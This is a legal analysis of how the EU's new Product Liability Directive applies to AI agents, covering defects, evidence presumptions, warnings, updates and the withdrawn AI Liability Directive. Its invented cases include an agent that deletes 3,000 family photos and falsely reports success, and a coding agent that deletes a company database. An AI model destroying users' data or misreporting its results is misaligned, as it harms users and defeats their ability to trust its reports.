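A directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

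Germany has since passed its law (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so victims in a country that passes its law late will have to rely on the old law for now. Courts there must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

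The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December". Under that wording, a product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither the new rules nor the old ones, which covered only products from before that date.

An agent already on sale stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification may bring it under the new ones, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a danger and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. Replacing the model inside an agent might not qualify if the manufacturer had planned for it.

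### Software as a product

Software is a product under the Directive, whether a customer installs it, uses it over the internet or pays for it by subscription. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for any defect in it.

EU product liability law does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader injured after following an Austrian newspaper column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this distinction in its recitals, the numbered introductory explanations that help courts interpret the rules. A company whose chatbot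 gives harmful advice will probably argue that the advice is only information. The victim can reply that the software that generated it is a product and that, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution".

The directive divides the parties around an agent in roughly this way:

| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Liable as the maker of a component if a defect in the model made the whole product defective |
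| Integrator | Liable as the manufacturer of the agent, including for defects in the model it chose |
| Deployer | Usually not liable, unless it sells the agent under its own brand, substantially modifies it or built it |
| User | Not liable, but a user who is injured may receive less if their own carelessness contributed |

The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost between themselves.

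The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that built its own diagnostic agent could be liable to a patient whom the agent injured. Januschewsky writes that a business does not become a manufacturer by using software internally. That is right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but not for a business that developed the software it uses.

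When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product can be liable. These rules help less when an American company sells an AI agent directly online, because there may be no importer and nothing to ship.

### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove negligence, but may still struggle to show what was wrong with a model that only its developer can examine.

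Under the directive, a claimant who has sued and presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present complex evidence in an understandable form, or to compile a new document from existing records. The directive leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law.

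In some situations, the court must presume part of the case:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
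| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The likely defect, the likely link, or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A wrong conclusion by an AI system will rarely be as obvious, particularly if the output looks normal.

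The presumption for difficult cases should therefore matter most. The recitals mention two sources of complexity: machine learning, and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant does not have to explain those workings or why the system is so hard to understand, but must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This is a lower standard than many national courts ordinarily require.

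Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make this presumption easier to obtain. The directive forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own unless it expressly allows them. It does not expressly allow this difference, so courts may have to decide whether the wording is valid.

Victims may also find that the records they need are gone. A victim normally has three years to sue, from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market. But the EU's AI Act lets many companies delete logs after six months, and a court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence it still has. A company that lawfully deleted a log before anyone complained could argue that it had withheld nothing.

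The claimant would be better off if the product could not keep the logs that the law required, because the court would presume a defect. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, this presumption will help only once the Act's logging duties apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

### When is a confident error a defect?

Nicolas expects that courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation. When an AI system was confidently wrong, both sides have a good argument.

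The manufacturer can point out that every statistical system makes mistakes, however well it is built. Courts judge a product by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a system that is never wrong. If every harmful error were a defect, the requirement to prove a defect would be meaningless. The directive also provides that a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better one exists, so the manufacturer is not liable merely because a competitor's system is more cautious.

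The claimant can accept all this and still object that the system gave no sign of doubt. People use fallible tools safely when they know which results to check. Most smoke alarms chirp when the battery runs low, and a buyer would reasonably consider one that died without warning unsafe. The directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. Software that screens scans for tumours has a similar purpose. The recitals also recognise a legitimate expectation that manufacturers design software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour.

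A claimant can use comparable systems to support the argument, although the existence of a better product cannot be the sole reason for finding a defect. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack an answer, which suggests that some guessing is avoidable. As more systems decline to answer or stop and ask, the public may become entitled to expect this behaviour.

Suppose two apps each read a million prescriptions and misread 1,000 of them. App A marks 900 of its misreadings as doubtful, while App B marks only 100. Both are 99.9% accurate, so a court that looked only at accuracy would miss that App A lets through 100 unmarked errors and App B lets through 900.

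App B's manufacturer could defend leaving out a warning if App A also marked 5% of its correct readings as doubtful. That would be about 50,000 false alarms, or roughly 55 for every misreading it caught, and people might start to ignore the warnings. A missing warning is therefore a much stronger sign of a defect if the manufacturer could have added a reliable one.

A claimant will probably do best by identifying a practical safeguard that the product lacked. For example, an app could compare each dose with the normal range for that medicine and refuse to continue if the dose was ten times too high. The argument about defects then resembles the one about negligence, since both depend on what a sensible designer would have included. But the claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer knew of the danger or behaved unreasonably, so a manufacturer that tested the app thoroughly and honestly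 believed it was safe can still be liable.

One successful claim could help other victims. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This principle is aimed at products such as life-sustaining medical devices. Thousands of customers may use the same version of an AI model, so a finding that it fails to signal doubt could apply to all of them. Manufacturers would reply that a model can be safe for one task and unsafe for another.

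The test for a defect is safety, not fitness for use, so a confident error that only makes a product less useful, such as recommending a bad restaurant, does not make it defective.

### Warnings

A company cannot avoid liability for an unsafe product by warning users that AI can make mistakes. Courts must consider how the company presents the product, including the instructions, but according to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Listing every conceivable side effect does not remove liability either. This is much less favorable to companies than the Georgia ruling that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim.

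Specific warnings should carry more weight. If an app's instructions clearly limit it to adult doses and it does not accept a child's age, people have less reason to expect it to be safe for children. But a company that advertises an agent as able to work unsupervised would struggle to rely on small print telling customers to supervise it.

Manufacturers must also allow for some carelessness by users, because foreseeable use includes reasonable lapses, such as a machine operator losing concentration. In experiments, even experienced doctors have deferred to wrong suggestions from a machine, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a user approving a confident answer without checking it.

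### Updates and continued learning

A manufacturer of ordinary goods can often avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs an agent on its own servers may never lose that control.

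The directive is less clear about whether a company has to replace a model once a better-calibrated one is available. It refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", but the recitals are mostly about security weaknesses, and a new version does not in itself prove that the old one was defective. A company that knew its agent was giving dangerous answers and withheld a working fix would be in a much weaker position than one that had only released a better model.

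Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Continued learning can even amount to a substantial modification, which restarts the ten-year period.

The directive answers much of Andreas Matthias's argument about machines that learn, at least for compensation. If the adaptive elevator in his example learned to close its doors on people, the manufacturer could be liable even if it had not foreseen this. But the executive it stranded would recover nothing for the missed meeting, because the directive does not cover that kind of loss.

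### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew, so failing to read accessible research does not excuse a company.

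As with foreseeability in negligence, the outcome depends largely on how broadly a court describes the problem. Nobody could have predicted that an app would misread one particular prescription, but testing could have revealed the defect that caused the error, a tendency to misread decimal points without signalling doubt.

The defence should also become harder to use over time. The relevant period includes the whole time the product is within the manufacturer's control, so knowledge that becomes available after release counts if the manufacturer can still update the product.

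Member states can exclude or limit this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A Finnish victim could therefore win a claim that a German victim with the same injury would lose.

### Three claims

In these invented cases, the product went on sale after the new rules took effect, in a country that has adopted them.

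Anna photographs a prescription for 1.0 mg tablets. Her medication app reads it as 10 mg, sets up a schedule and shows no warning. She takes ten times the correct dose for two days, collapses and spends a week in hospital.

Anna has suffered a personal injury, so she can claim her medical costs and lost wages. Compensation for pain depends on national law. If her health insurer paid for the treatment, it may be able to take over that part of the claim. She can ask the court to order the app company to disclose the photograph it received, the model's output and any tests involving decimal points. She would argue that the app was defective because it accepted an extreme dose without asking anyone to confirm it. If she proves that, the court should presume that the defect caused her injury, because an overdose is the kind of harm such a defect typically causes.

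The company could argue that the schedule was only information, or that Anna ignored the dose on the label. The first argument would be much weaker if the app controlled a dispenser that released the tablets. Ignoring the label might reduce her compensation, but a clause in the terms of service could not.

Tomas asks an agent on his home computer to remove duplicate photographs. The agent concludes that two similar albums are copies, deletes 3,000 family pictures and reports that everything went well. A specialist recovers them for €400.

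The directive covers the destruction of data that a person does not use for professional purposes, including the cost of recovering it. Januschewsky notes that victims will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, so Tomas's claim would not fail for being too small. He would have no financial loss if he could restore the photographs from a free backup. National law would determine whether he could receive anything for distress.

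If Tomas also used the photographs for his work, he would lose the claim. The recitals exclude data that somebody uses professionally, even if they also use it privately. The directive excludes physical property, however, only if it is used exclusively for work. If a faulty product destroyed a laptop that Tomas used for both purposes, the product's maker could therefore be liable for the laptop but not for the files on it.

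The third claimant is a Dutch software company whose coding agent deletes its customer database, much as an agent did at PocketOS. Rebuilding the records and compensating clients costs €80,000. The company recovers nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes data used for work. A self-employed consultant is an individual but would still have no claim for business data. Both would have to rely on contract or negligence law, where their suppliers' liability caps and exclusions might defeat their claims.

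| Claimant | Loss | Result under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Injury, treatment, lost wages | Covered, if she proves the defect and the link |
| Tomas | €400 to recover private photographs | Covered on the same conditions |
| Software company | €80,000 after losing its database | Not covered |

Anna can claim her lost wages because they resulted from an injury. If an app had wrongly shown her shift as cancelled, she might have lost the same wages but would have no claim under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own either. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system would need to use another law.

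Maria Keller's daughter would have the same problem, because the bank's agent did not injure her or damage her property. It did alter data, but those were the bank's professional records, not her private data. She would have to rely on her contract with the bank and the law on unauthorised payments.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent. The directive bans contract terms that exclude liability, but only for claims it covers, so it does not prevent this. Other laws might still make such an arrangement unenforceable, particularly against consumers.

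### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on carelessness easier by helping victims obtain evidence and prove causation. It would not have imposed strict liability, and victims would still have needed a claim under national law.

Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could have presumed that a company had breached its duty of care if it refused. Once a claimant had established fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. The claimant would always have had to show that the output, or the lack of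 one, caused the damage.

Suppose a developer carelessly skipped tests for a known weakness, and its model later gave a business a wrong answer. Without the presumption, the business may have to prove that the tests would have prevented that answer. The presumption would have required the developer to show that the tests would not have prevented it.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. People would call the charger "cheap, dangerous junk", van Sparrentak said,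 and expect the manufacturer to pay.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. The case for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive is strongest for injuries and damage to private property, where the Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation without proving fault. A second law with its own presumptions could have added cost and confusion while helping few of these victims.

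Van Sparrentak's comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because the new rules already treat an AI product that injures someone much like a faulty charger. But Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation. The AI Act sets duties and fines, but the fines don't compensate victims.

Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover AI during testing and development. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have drawn attention to harm from systems that companies have not yet released. The Product Liability Directive covers only products on the market or in service, and it is doubtful whether a research model in a test environment qualifies. Even if it did, a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under the directive. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry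 out cyberattacks on their own.

Reviving the 2022 proposal would help some businesses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, because fault-based claims are not limited to individuals or to data used privately. But the proposal let each country decide which losses to compensate. French law can compensate a business for purely financial loss caused by someone else's carelessness, whereas German negligence law generally does not. Making causation easier to prove would therefore help a French company more than a German one, and would help neither if nobody had been careless.
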